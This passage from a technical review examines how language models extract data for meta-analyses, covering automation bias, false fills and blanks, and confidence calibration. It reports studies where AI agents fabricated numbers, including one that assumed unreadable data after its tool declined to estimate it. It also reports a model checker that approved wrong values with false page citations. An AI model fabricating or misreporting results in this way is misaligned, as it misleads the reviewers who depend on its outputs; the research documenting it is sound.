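Lin and Yeh report no validation data for their system. They describe its human steps as a way to build trust, not as proven improvements in quality, and they leave open whether human oversight would make the results more or less accurate. This is a fair challenge to the whole case for human checking, because a person who overrules a correct value makes the table worse, and earlier research on human extractors gives no reason to assume this is rare.

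### What it costs to check everything

The review of COVID-19 simulations shows why teams look for faster ways to extract data. Full extraction took from February to December 2024, even with software that stored the documents and flagged disagreements. Two people filled in each of the table's 11,256 cells, which covered 21 fields for each of 536 papers. Cinar and colleagues later ran the same task with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 for well under $10 per model. GPT-5's entries matched the agreed human values about 82% of the time, with partial credit for partial matches. Accuracy in individual fields ranged from 32% to 100% across the two models.

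A model that is wrong in nearly one field in five can't replace human extraction, but it can change people's work from extracting values to checking them. If a person could confirm each cell in two minutes, checking the whole table would take 375 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work. This estimate assumes that the model correctly marks where it found each value and that a person can confirm the value at a glance, which is possible for a sample size but not for whether a team involved several disciplines.

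Agreement between models may help direct human checking. Cinar and colleagues suggest that low agreement between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on a field may indicate invented values. Where the two models agreed with each other but not with the human entry, the human entry may have been wrong. People could check both groups first, although two models from the same developer may share mistakes.

### A model as the checker

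A team could also have a person extract the data and a model check them. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024. They asked the model to compare 10 documents from a review of how urban planning affects health with the data a person had extracted from them.

The model described the extraction as accurate and suggested some changes. The researchers thought that 4 of its 15 corrections to citation details and 8 of the 38 passages it proposed adding might be useful. Many of the other suggestions repeated entries already in the table, and 4 of the proposed passages did not come from the document under review.

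The researchers then planted errors in the data and repeated the test. The model caught 2 of 39. It caught one of ten wrong publication dates and confirmed the other nine. It noticed one of four unrelated sentences they had inserted, and it missed all seven wrong policy objective types. When they swapped the contents of two columns, and of rows belonging to different documents, the model approved all 40 affected cells and cited page numbers as support.

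The page numbers are worrying because a human checker would use them to decide whether to trust the model. In the running example, a model that approved 12 for the journal article and cited page 6 would seem to have checked that number against the page, even though page 6 gives 14.

The test was small and used a single model. It probably made the task harder by giving the model five documents at a time and asking for all the checks in one prompt. A current model that received one field and one page at a time would probably catch many more errors. But the first round, which had no planted errors, revealed almost nothing about the model's reliability as a checker, because the data it approved was good. Only the second round, with planted errors, showed that the model would also approve bad data. Any team can run this second round on its own model and staff.

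### How people respond to a system's answer

Human checking protects a table only if people disagree with the system when it is wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a system's wrong answers over-reliance or automation bias, and it affects experts too. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

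The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced group's accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

These figures may overstate the danger in evidence extraction. Rating a mammogram takes judgement, whereas a reviewer who opens the article can see the 14 in the table. But the reviewer might not open it, or might look only at the row the system has highlighted. If the system has highlighted deaths at day 28, the number there will match, and the reviewer may not notice that the row is wrong. A long run of correct values, like the ten at the start of the mammogram study, could make this more likely.

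### Wording, length and stated doubt

How a system expresses doubt also affects how much people rely on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Further analysis suggested they were less likely to accept wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

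*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' explanations. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's confidence made people's confidence more realistic and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

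The second result depends on the model's confidence being useful. If the model is overconfident, like the invented one, wording that accurately reflects its confidence will lead people to trust it too much. The finding about length matters for extraction because many systems give a paragraph of reasoning for each value. A short quotation from the source may be safer because the checker can compare it with the document, while a fluent explanation can make a wrong value more convincing.

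### Ranges and disagreements

A table that shows uncertainty may lose only a little of its readers' trust, though some people worry that readers will stop trusting it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on topics such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw one recognised that the figure was less certain, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements of uncertainty, and numerical ranges had little effect.

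This supports giving a range for a single estimate, such as an interval around the death rate. It is weaker support for showing 12 and 14 side by side, because disagreement between sources is a different kind of uncertainty. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) found that error ranges and probabilities usually had neutral or positive effects on audiences, while disagreement among experts tended to have negative ones. Readers may therefore react worse to two conflicting counts than to a range, even when showing both counts describes the evidence more accurately.

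Disagreement can also make readers more careful. Braasch, Rouet and colleagues (2012), in *Readers' use of source information in text comprehension*, gave people short news reports in which two sources either agreed or contradicted each other. Readers paid more attention to the sources, and remembered them better, when the claims conflicted. Supporters of separate reporting hope for this behaviour, but remembering the sources doesn't mean that readers can judge correctly which one to use.

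Trust is also an incomplete measure for a review team, because a reader who trusts a table less when two of its sources conflict may be responding sensibly. It would be more useful to know whether the reader then makes a better decision, such as delaying a choice about the drug until the investigators explain the two missing deaths, but the experiments on trust do not show this.

### The missing experiment on reviewers

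None of these experiments tested professional reviewers checking an extraction table. Most participants were members of the public, with no responsibility for the result and no source document to consult. The radiologists were more like professional reviewers, but their task was different. The extraction studies did use experienced reviewers, though mainly to measure the model's errors rather than how many of those errors a reviewer would miss in normal work.

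A direct test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could plant errors in a finished table, as Stewart-Evans and colleagues did, and randomly assign reviewers to different versions of it. Some would see only the values, while others would also see confidence scores, a highlighted passage or both conflicting sources. The researchers would record the share of errors each group caught, the correct values it changed and the time it took.

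Such a trial would need to be much larger than the existing studies. To reliably tell reviewers who catch 80% of errors from those who catch 90%, each group would need to face about 200 planted errors, or more if each reviewer checked many of them, because one person's misses are not independent. The rate of planted errors should also be close to the system's real error rate, since reviewers who find a mistake on every page will probably read more carefully than those who find one every hundred pages.

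## Whether models leave a field empty when the value is missing

People checking a table take a long time to confirm that a value is absent, so it matters a lot whether the model leaves the right fields empty. The model can make a false fill, where it enters a value that the source doesn't give for that field, or a false blank, where it leaves a field empty even though the source gives the value.

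False fills are harmful under all four views. The conference abstract in the running example doesn't mention deaths. If a system enters 0 of 100 for it anyway, software that resolves conflicts has three counts to choose from, one of them invented. A table with a row for each source shows a disagreement that doesn't exist. A person checking the entry has no passage to compare it with.

If a team sets a reliability threshold using only fields that had values, the error rate may be higher than expected when some values are missing. Suppose the threshold gave a 5% error rate on those fields, and the team applies it to 1,000 fields, 200 of which have no value in the source. If the system answers the other 800, about 40 of those answers will be wrong. If it also fills half of the 200 with enough confidence to pass, that adds 100 errors, and the error rate among released values becomes 140/900,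 or 15.6%.

### How a form produces false fills

Completion pressure, a model's tendency to supply a value because the form has a field for it, can also serve as a warning sign. *Beyond Logprobs* tests this idea with a system called ExtractConf, which compares two readings of a document. In the field-led reading, the model fills in each named field. In the document-led reading, it lists the values that stand out on the page. A value found only in the field-led reading is suspect. For the conference abstract, the field-led reading might return 0 deaths, while the document-led list would include the number of patients but have no entry for deaths.

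The comparison can also cast doubt on correct values. If a journal article gives the 14 deaths only in a footnote, the document-led reading may miss them, and the correct count will look invented.

The test used GPT-4o on 267 fields from business invoices, about 27% of which the model got wrong. A classifier trained on other invoice fields combined 40 signals, including agreement between the readings, token probabilities and the legibility of the page. It separated right values from wrong ones much better than the usual confidence scores did:

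| Source of the confidence score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Token probabilities | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.744 |
| Classifier without the document-led reading | 0.911 |
| Full ExtractConf classifier | 0.928 |

Most of the gain came from training a classifier and from its signals other than the document-led reading. A version that used only signals from text-recognition software reached an AUROC of 0.896. Adding the document-led reading raised AUROC by only 0.017, but it also cut selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, from 0.065 to 0.043.

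One of the paper's main results, 99.1% accuracy when the system answers the 80% of fields it is most confident about, cannot be right as stated. The model got 73.3% of all fields right, so even a perfect confidence ranking could reach at most 91.6% (0.733/0.80). The abstract gives the same 99.1% for "the top confidence band", which is possible if that band is small enough.

The results also group all wrong values together, so they don't show how often GPT-4o filled a field that should have been empty. They support using two different readings to find errors, but are only indirect evidence about missing values.

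### Real numbers in the wrong field

A false fill may be an invented number or a real number that belongs somewhere else. One of ExtractConf's signals is whether the value appears anywhere in the document. This can expose an invented number, but it would miss deaths at day 28 entered in the field for day 90, because that number does appear in the document.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRigor*, traced an error of this kind to a finished report. The trial, SELECT2, compared removing the blood clot plus medical treatment with medical treatment alone in people with large strokes. The field called for deaths from any cause by 90 days. OpenHands CLI, a general-purpose AI agent, entered deaths in hospital instead. The trial's article gives both sets of figures:

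| Outcome | Clot removal | Medical treatment alone | Risk ratio | Difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 42 of 178 (23.6%) | 44 of 174 (25.3%) | 0.93 | 1.7 percentage points |
| Deaths by 90 days | 68 of 177 (38.4%) | 71 of 171 (41.5%) | 0.93 | 3.1 percentage points |

The two risk ratios are nearly identical, so a plausibility check on the ratio would miss the mistake. But the wrong figures make the treatment's absolute benefit look about half as large as it is. They also give the trial about half the weight it should have in a fixed-effect analysis, because they include fewer deaths. The agent's final report still listed the wrong figures as deaths by 90 days.

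A second agent, Codex CLI, left the result missing. This was a false blank, since the article gives the 90-day figures, but a reviewer who saw the gap could have looked them up. OpenHands CLI entered the hospital deaths, even though the core instructions for both agents were not to combine results from different time points and to return "unresolved" when the evidence was insufficient.

Errors of this type were common in an earlier study, *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026), in which GPT-5.2 and the openly available Qwen3-VL extracted statistical associations from 52 papers in five research fields. The study's F1 scores combine the share of a model's entries that were right with the share of the reference entries it found. When the models read one paper at a time or a whole set together, average F1 was 0.72 for the country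 of a study and 0.70 for its sample size. It fell to 0.26 for pairs of variables, where the model had to identify the predictor and the outcome. Both models scored 0.00 on full records, which also included the statistical method, the conditions and the effect size.

The models often extracted the right items but linked them incorrectly. In the tasks involving pairs of variables, 15.5% of the wrong entries swapped the predictor and the outcome. When the models read one paper at a time and also had to attach a method or an effect size, 21.6% of the wrong entries linked a real pair to the wrong method, effect size or conditions.

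The score of zero probably understates how well the models did, because every part of a record had to match and a single annotator made the reference standard. Tan and D'Souza also report that the models recovered 45% of the full records in papers with up to five records and 32% in papers with 31 or more, figures that cannot come from the same scoring as the zero.

The drop on crowded papers shows that removing the form would not solve the problem. A model that lists whatever it finds is less likely to invent a value, but it will leave out more of the values the paper contains.

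### Numbers with no source

Invented values are easier to recognise, at least for someone with access to the system's working files. In the first section's example, an agent running on MiniMax-M3 reconstructed a study's unreadable data for a meta-analysis. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* reports that the tool that fetched the study had explicitly declined to estimate the numbers, but the agent assumed a weight gain of about 2,800 grams in the control group.

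One of the pooled results was a standardised difference of −2.55 with a p-value of 0.047, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. A slightly different assumption could have raised the p-value above 0.05. A reader who saw only the p-value would have had no reason to suspect that some of the underlying data was guessed.

Some models fabricated results far more often than others. The evaluation found fabricated metrics, tables or charts in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. But in 77.5% of all runs, the agent drew conclusions that its own method did not support, and such conclusions were about equally common in all eight systems. Stronger models may therefore invent fewer numbers but still use real results to support the wrong claims. This evidence is indirect, because the tasks were whole research projects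 and another AI system labelled most of the failures.

### Direct tests of abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025) tested whether 20 models decline questions they cannot answer. Its 20 datasets include questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Those models are now more than a year old, and most of the questions did not involve finding a value in a document.

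GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, showed the same weakness in a 2026 multiple-choice legal test, where it chose an answer for 60% of the items that had no correct option. Its mean stated confidence in those choices was 0.91, so a confidence threshold of 0.90 would probably have accepted many of them. A list of options may create the same pressure to answer as a form does, since both imply that an answer exists.

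The test closest to a review team's work points to the opposite fault. Xie and colleagues took ten published reviews and listed 405 combinations of a study and a result that the review wanted from it. Two researchers found a complete result for 195 of them. The other 210 had no complete and undisputed result, so a system should not have delivered one. Five systems attempted the extraction, first with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and later with GPT-6.1 Terra. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of complete results:

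| System | DeepSeek: right | DeepSeek: wrong | Terra: right | Terra: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRigor | 170 | 29 | 134 | 10 |
| Codex CLI | 165 | 30 | 120 | 6 |
| OpenHands CLI | 140 | 39 | 115 | 8 |
| meta-pipe | 79 | 24 | 57 | 1 |
| Manalyzer | 63 | 1 | 58 | 3 |

MetaRigor is the researchers' own system, meta-pipe is the review system that Lin and Yeh released without validation data, and Manalyzer is another tool for automated meta-analysis.

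The wrong results include both misread numbers and false fills, where a system entered a value for a combination that had no result. If all 29 of MetaRigor's errors with DeepSeek had been false fills, it would have filled 14% of the 210 combinations that lacked a result. The upper limit for OpenHands CLI is 39 of 210, or 19%. With Terra, no system could have filled more than 5%. These limits don't cover partly completed results, which the scoring left out.

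With Terra, however, every system also delivered fewer correct results. MetaRigor failed to deliver 61 of the 195 available results correctly, compared with 25 with the older model. Either a more cautious model or one that often failed to finish the task would produce this pattern. Either way, the newer model's main weakness in this test was probably false blanks.

MetaRigor also guards against false fills by defining in its instructions which facts the model may use for each result and forbidding it to fill in missing numbers. When the researchers removed these rules, wrong results with DeepSeek rose from 29 to 40 and correct ones fell from 170 to 162.

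The system also discards any result containing a number that has no valid location in the source. This step removed six wrong results and four right ones. The effect was small partly because a number put in the wrong field still has a valid location. The system checks that the cited passage exists, but not that it supports the entry.

### From a single cell to the conclusion

For another stroke trial in the same review, RESCUE-Japan LIMIT, meta-pipe recorded that 58 treated patients had died or needed constant care at 90 days, but the correct number was 36. If the other figures were right, this error multiplied the trial's risk ratio by 58/36, or about 1.6, which could turn an apparent benefit into an apparent harm. The system used the wrong count in its statistical calculations and in the manuscript.

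False blanks can also change what a review concludes. Six studies reported recovery with little or no disability, but Codex CLI returned a result from only one of them. That left too few studies to pool, and the system could not finish rating the certainty of the evidence. A reader could have wrongly concluded that few studies had reported the outcome.

Small extraction errors matter most in calculations that need every study. Tan and D'Souza asked the models how many papers in each set had more than 100 participants. The models answered correctly in only 20% of cases, even though their F1 for extracting the sample sizes was 0.66. The models got the average sample size wrong in more than 60% of cases, because leaving out one paper changes the average.

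### A test with planted absences

A review team can measure false fills by giving the system documents that it knows lack the value:

1. The team chooses articles that report the value and makes a second copy of each. From the copy, it removes the value everywhere it appears, including the abstract, tables and figures, along with any numbers that would let a reader calculate it.
2. It leaves similar numbers in place. For deaths at 90 days, these could be deaths at day 28, deaths in hospital and deaths in the control group. Without them, the test would detect invention but not misplacement.
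3. It adds some unedited documents in which two people have independently confirmed that the value is missing, in case the edited copies contain gaps that give the answer away.
4. It mixes all the documents together and runs the system with its normal form and prompt.
5. It calculates the false-fill rate from the documents without the value and the false-blank rate from the documents with it. Wrong values in the second group count separately.

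The team should also search the document for each number the system entered in a field that should be empty. If the number is there, the system probably put it in the wrong field, and a stricter definition of the field may help. If it isn't there, the system invented or calculated it.

A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between two systems with opposite faults. Suppose each makes 36 errors in 400 documents:

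| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False fills in 100 documents without the value | 30 | 2 |
| False blanks in 300 documents with the value | 6 | 34 |
| Errors in the test | 9% | 9% |
| Expected errors if 52% of values are missing | 16.5% | 6.5% |

The last row uses the share of combinations without a complete result in Xie and colleagues' ten reviews (210 of 405). With that many values missing, System A would make more than twice as many errors as System B, but it would make fewer than System B if nearly every value were available. A team therefore needs both rates and an estimate of how many values its own sources lack.

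To show that a model makes false fills in fewer than 1% of documents, a team would need to test it on about 300 documents, preferably from many different journals and authors, without finding a single false fill.

A more general answer would require researchers to run this test with current models on full trial reports and regulatory files. They should give the same documents to human extractors, who may also fill gaps with plausible numbers. They should also compare a form that requires a value, a form with an explicit "not reported" option, and a document-led list. If requiring a value causes many more false fills than the other two designs, completion pressure is a large part of the problem, and changing the form should help. If all three designs produce similar rates, the main problem is how the model reads the documents. If false fills fall only when false blanks rise by a similar amount,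 the model is no better at identifying missing values, and the team can only choose which error it prefers.

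## Whether confidence tracks correctness when sources conflict

A model that correctly leaves absent values blank can still enter a wrong value when its sources disagree. Withholding values below a confidence threshold lowers the error rate only if wrong values tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Suppose 30 of 100 values taken from conflicting sources are wrong, and the confidence scores are no better than chance at showing which. A threshold that withholds half the values leaves about 15 errors among the other 50, so the error rate is still about 30%, and it also withholds about 35 correct values. The statistical guarantees described earlier don't help with such a score, because they would meet a 5% error target only by withholding nearly everything.

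### Health questions with right and wrong documents

The most direct test comes from Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*. They used HealthContradict, a set of 920 yes/no health questions, each with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. Six openly available models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered every question under five conditions. The confidence score was the probability a model gave its chosen answer when yes and no were the only options. The averages were:

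| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 | 0.665 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.057 | 0.813 |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 0.456 | 0.477 |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 0.084 | 0.754 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% | 0.168 | 0.654 |

With only the incorrect page, the models did worse than coin flips, and their confidence did not help identify the errors. The shifts that Han and colleagues report imply that accuracy was 49 percentage points lower with the incorrect page than with the correct one, while average confidence was only about 5 points lower.

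However, the models were instructed to answer from the page, so a model that repeated the incorrect page was following instructions. Extraction models are also supposed to report what their source says. Given only the registry entry from the running example, a model should return 12 with high confidence, even if the true count is 14. The conditions with both pages are a better test of conflict, and in those the scores were somewhat informative, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.75.

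Reversing the order of the two pages also changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first, by an average of 11 points. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B assigned a probability of almost 1 to "yes" in one order and almost 1 to "no" in the other. The pages may not have contradicted each other, since one said that workouts raise protective HDL cholesterol and reduce triglycerides, and the other said that exercise doesn't lower cholesterol directly.

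A team can easily check for this problem by extracting each field twice, with the document order reversed the second time. If the system returns 12 when the registry comes first and 14 when the article does, it should mark the field as in conflict, whatever its confidence.

The newest model in the test, Qwen3.5-9B, did much better when given both pages. Its accuracy differed by only 2 points between the two page orders, which could be chance, and its ECE was below 0.04 in both. But with the incorrect page alone, it answered only 36.5% of questions correctly. Han and colleagues tested small models and switched off the reasoning mode in two of them, so larger models that reason before answering may do better still. The documents were web pages written for the general public, which are very different from trial reports.

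### Subtracting the risk of a confident error

Han and colleagues also built a conflict-aware score, which lowers a model's confidence when the answer resembles earlier confident mistakes:

s = (1 − α)c − αr

c is the model's confidence, r is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong despite a confidence above 0.7, and α sets the balance between them. A simple classifier estimates r from the model's probabilities and from numerical summaries of the question and documents. With α = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, an answer with c = 0.95 and r = 0.6 scores 0.175, while one with c = 0.80 and r = 0.1 scores 0.35. The system would therefore release the less confident answer first.

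The researchers trained the classifier on 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 184. The accuracy of the released answers, averaged over the six models, was:

| Target coverage | Incorrect page only: confidence | Incorrect page only: conflict-aware | Both, incorrect first: confidence | Both, incorrect first: conflict-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| 50% | 40.4% | 60.8% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
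| 25% | 39.2% | 72.6% | 79.7% | 94.1% |

When the model had only the incorrect page, raising the confidence threshold did not improve accuracy. The conflict-aware score beat confidence by 7.2, 20.4 and 33.4 points at the three levels of coverage. When the model had both pages, with the incorrect one first, the margins were 3.6, 10.4 and 14.4 points.

The comparison is not entirely even because many answers tied at a confidence close to 1, so the confidence threshold often released more answers than intended, averaging about 40% at the 25% target. This probably explains little of the gain. With both pages, four models released nearly the same share of answers under either score at that target and still gained about 13 points on average. But 25% of the test set is only 46 questions, so one answer changes a model's accuracy by 2 points.

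A larger limitation is that the researchers trained the classifier on answers labelled right or wrong under the same condition in which they tested it. A review team doesn't know in advance which fields rest on a misleading document. Han and colleagues also tried a version trained on changes between conditions, which treated an answer as risky if the model's confidence was more than 0.3 lower than with the correct page alone. Its AUROC was 0.460 with the incorrect page and 0.581 with both pages, compared with 0.718 and 0.725 for the original classifier. The model's unadjusted confidence did better than this version in both cases.

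This failure makes sense, because confidence hardly fell when the models were wrong. The researchers did not test whether the classifier would work in one condition after being trained on labelled errors from another. The classifier may also have learned which health topics and styles of web page tend to mislead, and those patterns would not apply to regulatory files.

### Stated confidence in abstract screening

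Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, tested models' stated confidence on an earlier stage of reviewing, deciding from abstracts which studies to read in full. Their open-source tool, OLIVER, prompted models for a decision and a confidence between 0 and 1. They tested it on two reviews, one with 821 abstracts and the other with 7,741.

On the smaller review, ECE ranged from 0.05 for Claude Sonnet to 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini. On the larger one, it ranged from 0.06 for GPT-5 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest figures should be read with caution. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human reviewers on 78% of abstracts in the larger review, so its ECE would have been only 0.22 even if it had claimed to be certain every time. It may have given very low confidence to many correct decisions, or the calculation may have compared confidence with whether the reviewers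 included an abstract, instead of whether the model's decision was right. In the second case, the figures would be a poor measure of how well the models judged their own accuracy.

Godhwani and Benrimoh also had a second model review the first model's decisions, and averaged the two confidences. On the larger review, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5-nano had ECEs of 0.23 and 0.35 individually, and between 0.05 and 0.08 together. The lowest ECE came from a rule that included a study only if both models agreed. This rule found only 70 of the 659 abstracts the human reviewers selected. More than 90% of the abstracts were irrelevant, so a system could be right about most of them, and well calibrated overall, while missing nearly nine in ten of the studies reviewers wanted. Extraction has the same problem when conflicts are rare, because easy fields make up most of the average.

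### Agreement among reruns

Repeated runs give a more promising signal. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, had seven models judge whether 10 papers on brain organoids, small pieces of lab-grown tissue, met 23 reporting criteria. Each model repeated the task five times. The majority answer matched the human reviewers more often when the runs agreed:

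| Split among five runs | Agreement as a confidence | Majority answer matched the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 | 93.2% |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 65.0% |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 55.2% |

Higher agreement goes with higher accuracy, but agreement overstates accuracy in every row, so a team would need to replace the raw agreement with the accuracy it measures on checked fields. These percentages also exclude the 20.9% of assessments on which two human reviewers disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

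Checking only the answers on which the five runs disagreed would miss many errors. Unanimous answers were much more reliable than split ones, but they made up 82% to 93% of each model's answers, so they still accounted for roughly half of the wrong majority answers.

### Errors that every run repeats

Comparing runs doesn't reveal an error that all of them share. In a separate task, Romanov and colleagues asked the models to extract data from 18 articles on how calcium binds to troponin, a protein in heart muscle. Across the models, 76.4% of the items were right in all five runs, 19.2% were right in some and wrong in others, and 4.4% were wrong in all five. A typical run got about 11% of items wrong. If errors in different runs were independent, all five runs would be wrong on about one item in 60,000, rather than the observed rate of about one in 23.

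The runs used the same model, prompt and file, so they were not independent. Two of the hardest papers were available only as scanned images, and the text-recognition software corrupted the exponents in their numbers. Rereading such a file does not recover the original exponents. In some of the difficult papers, the tables also listed constants that contradicted the value in the text, so a model that habitually takes numbers from tables would repeat the same error.

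Using different models helps when one model repeats an error that others don't make. Claude Opus 4.7 got nothing right on one 1987 paper across five runs, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 94.3% on it. In the organoid task, the majority answer from five runs of one model matched the reviewers at most 89.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the majority answer from three different models and 93.3% for that from five.

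However, different models cannot correct an error in the file or find a conflict in a document they don't have. Models also share some preferences among sources, so even when they have both documents, they may agree on the registry's figure without a good reason.

### Scoring each field

Another method has a second model check the finished record. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, describe CONSTRUCT, a tool from their company, Cleanlab. It calls the second model five times and gives it the original instructions, the document and the extracted record. In some calls the model scores the whole record, and in some it scores each field. In others it lists the fields that look wrong, and the tool gives those fields 0.1 and the rest 0.9. The tool then averages the scores for each field.

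Scores for whole documents are too coarse for a long table. In one test with 56 categories of personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right but produced a fully correct record for only 46.0% of documents. A reviewer who knows only that a document contains an error would have to recheck all 56 fields.

CONSTRUCT combines field scores into a document score using the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more influence than the ordinary mean does. If three fields score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the ordinary mean is 0.74 but the harmonic mean is 0.30. On all four test datasets, CONSTRUCT ranked wrong fields better than asking the checking model about all fields at once or about each field separately.

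Goh and Mueller present these scores as a way to rank likely errors, not as calibrated probabilities. They tested the tool on business documents and data tables. The checking model receives the same document as the model that extracted the data, so it could detect that 14 came from the wrong row, but not that a registry entry outside the document lists 12.

They also found that reference standards can conceal conflicts. In a public dataset of leases, one contract gave a term of five years, "from January 1, 2009 to December 31, 2014", while its registration certificate gave the end date as December 31, 2013. The reference answer was 2014, with no explanation. A five-year term from the start date would end in 2013, so a model that gave this more plausible date would lose credit, as would one that reported the conflict. If confidence scores were tested against this reference answer, low confidence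 in 2014 would also count against the model.

### Agents that search repeatedly

Uncertainty builds up when an agent runs several searches before it answers. It might find the wrong trial, then read an outdated registry entry, then choose between two conflicting counts. A single confidence estimate at the end has to account for the uncertainty from all of these steps.

In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked agents how confident they were in their evidence after each search, and then how confident they were in their answer. In four models not specially trained for calibration, confidence in the evidence after the last search was better calibrated than confidence in the answer, although the latter ranked answers slightly better in some models. Tests of one model's internal activity suggested that its confidence in the answer largely followed its earlier confidence in the evidence.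 Asking an agent whether it is sure of its answer may therefore add little to asking whether its evidence was good enough.

DualStake trains an agent on both confidences. A correct answer earns a reward equal to the stated confidence and a wrong answer loses the same amount, with confidences below 0.1 or above 0.9 counted as those limits. The average results for Qwen2.5-7B on eight sets of factual questions were:

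| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for correct answers only | 37.0% | 0.518 | 0.552 |
| Same model, confidences rescaled afterwards | 37.0% | 0.151 | 0.538 |
| DualStake | 37.5% | 0.178 | 0.712 |

Rescaling gave the lowest ECE but left the ranking of answers close to chance. DualStake had a slightly higher ECE but would be much more useful for deciding which answers to withhold.

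The reward is flawed if the aim is an exact probability. An answer with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the stated confidence, so the agent gets more by stating 0.9 than 0.7. The reward thus encourages the agent to separate likely right answers from likely wrong ones, but the stated confidences would still need recalibration. The models had only 4 to 7 billion parameters and searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the tests didn't focus on conflicting sources. Teams that use commercial models usually can't retrain them this way, but they can ask for a confidence score after each search and keep all the scores.

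### Checking calibration in practice

Averages across field types can be misleading. In *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026), 22 openly available models extracted six fields from 888 papers on automating literature reviews. The best accuracy for publication year was 97%. For fields that could have several labels, the best overlap with human labels was 0.70 for subject area, 0.61 for review stage and 0.37 for computational approach.

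Suppose a system gives every value a confidence of 0.80 and is right on 95 of 100 dates and 65 of 100 judgements about method. Its combined accuracy is 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is 15 points too low for the dates and 15 points too high for the judgements. Averaging across all fields can hide calibration errors on fields with conflicting sources in the same way.

A team can check its own system as follows:

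1. Divide the fields into types, such as copied numbers, calculated numbers and judgements. Put fields with conflicting sources in a separate group.
2. Draw a random sample of documents that nobody used to write the prompt or set the threshold. For studies with several reports, keep the reports together.
3. Have two people extract the values independently and settle their differences. They should record unresolved conflicts as conflicts, so that the reference standard doesn't arbitrarily favour one source.
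4. Run the system exactly as the team will use it, with the same file conversion and number of reruns. Where there are several documents, run it in both orders.
5. For each type of field, compare confidence with accuracy, and calculate the AUROC and the selective risk at the planned threshold.
6. Put an interval around each result. If 18 of 20 values at 0.95 confidence are right, the 95% interval for accuracy is about 70% to 97%, which is too wide to detect overconfidence. With 90 of 100 right, the interval is about 83% to 94%, which suggests that 0.95 is slightly too high.
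7. Repeat the check whenever the model, prompt or document software changes.

The intervals in step 6 treat the values as independent. If several come from one article, the team should instead calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole studies.

Step 7 matters because a new version can behave very differently. On the troponin task, DeepSeek V4 scored 17.6 percentage points higher than V3.2 (Romanov et al.). Scores can also vary within one version. Kimi K2.6 scored 95.2% in one run and 78% to 80% in the other four, so the team can't tell from a single rerun whether an update helped. The team should also set aside some labelled documents for later checks, because after several rounds of adjusting the prompt to the same sample, the system will perform better on that sample than on new documents.

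### Correcting for an unreliable judge

Labelling is expensive, so teams may use another model to judge which values are right. The judge's mistakes distort the calibration results, but teams can correct for them with a smaller human-labelled sample. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a system's values, and on the labelled sample it accepts 95% of the right values and 40% of the wrong ones. If a is the true accuracy, then 0.95a + 0.40(1 − a) = 0.80, so a is about 0.73.

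This common correction is unreliable when the judge accepts wrong values almost as often as right ones. If it accepts 95% of right values and 85% of wrong ones, an acceptance rate of 90% implies an accuracy of 50%, while a rate of 92% implies 70%. A sampling error of two percentage points in the acceptance rate would therefore shift the corrected accuracy by 20 points.

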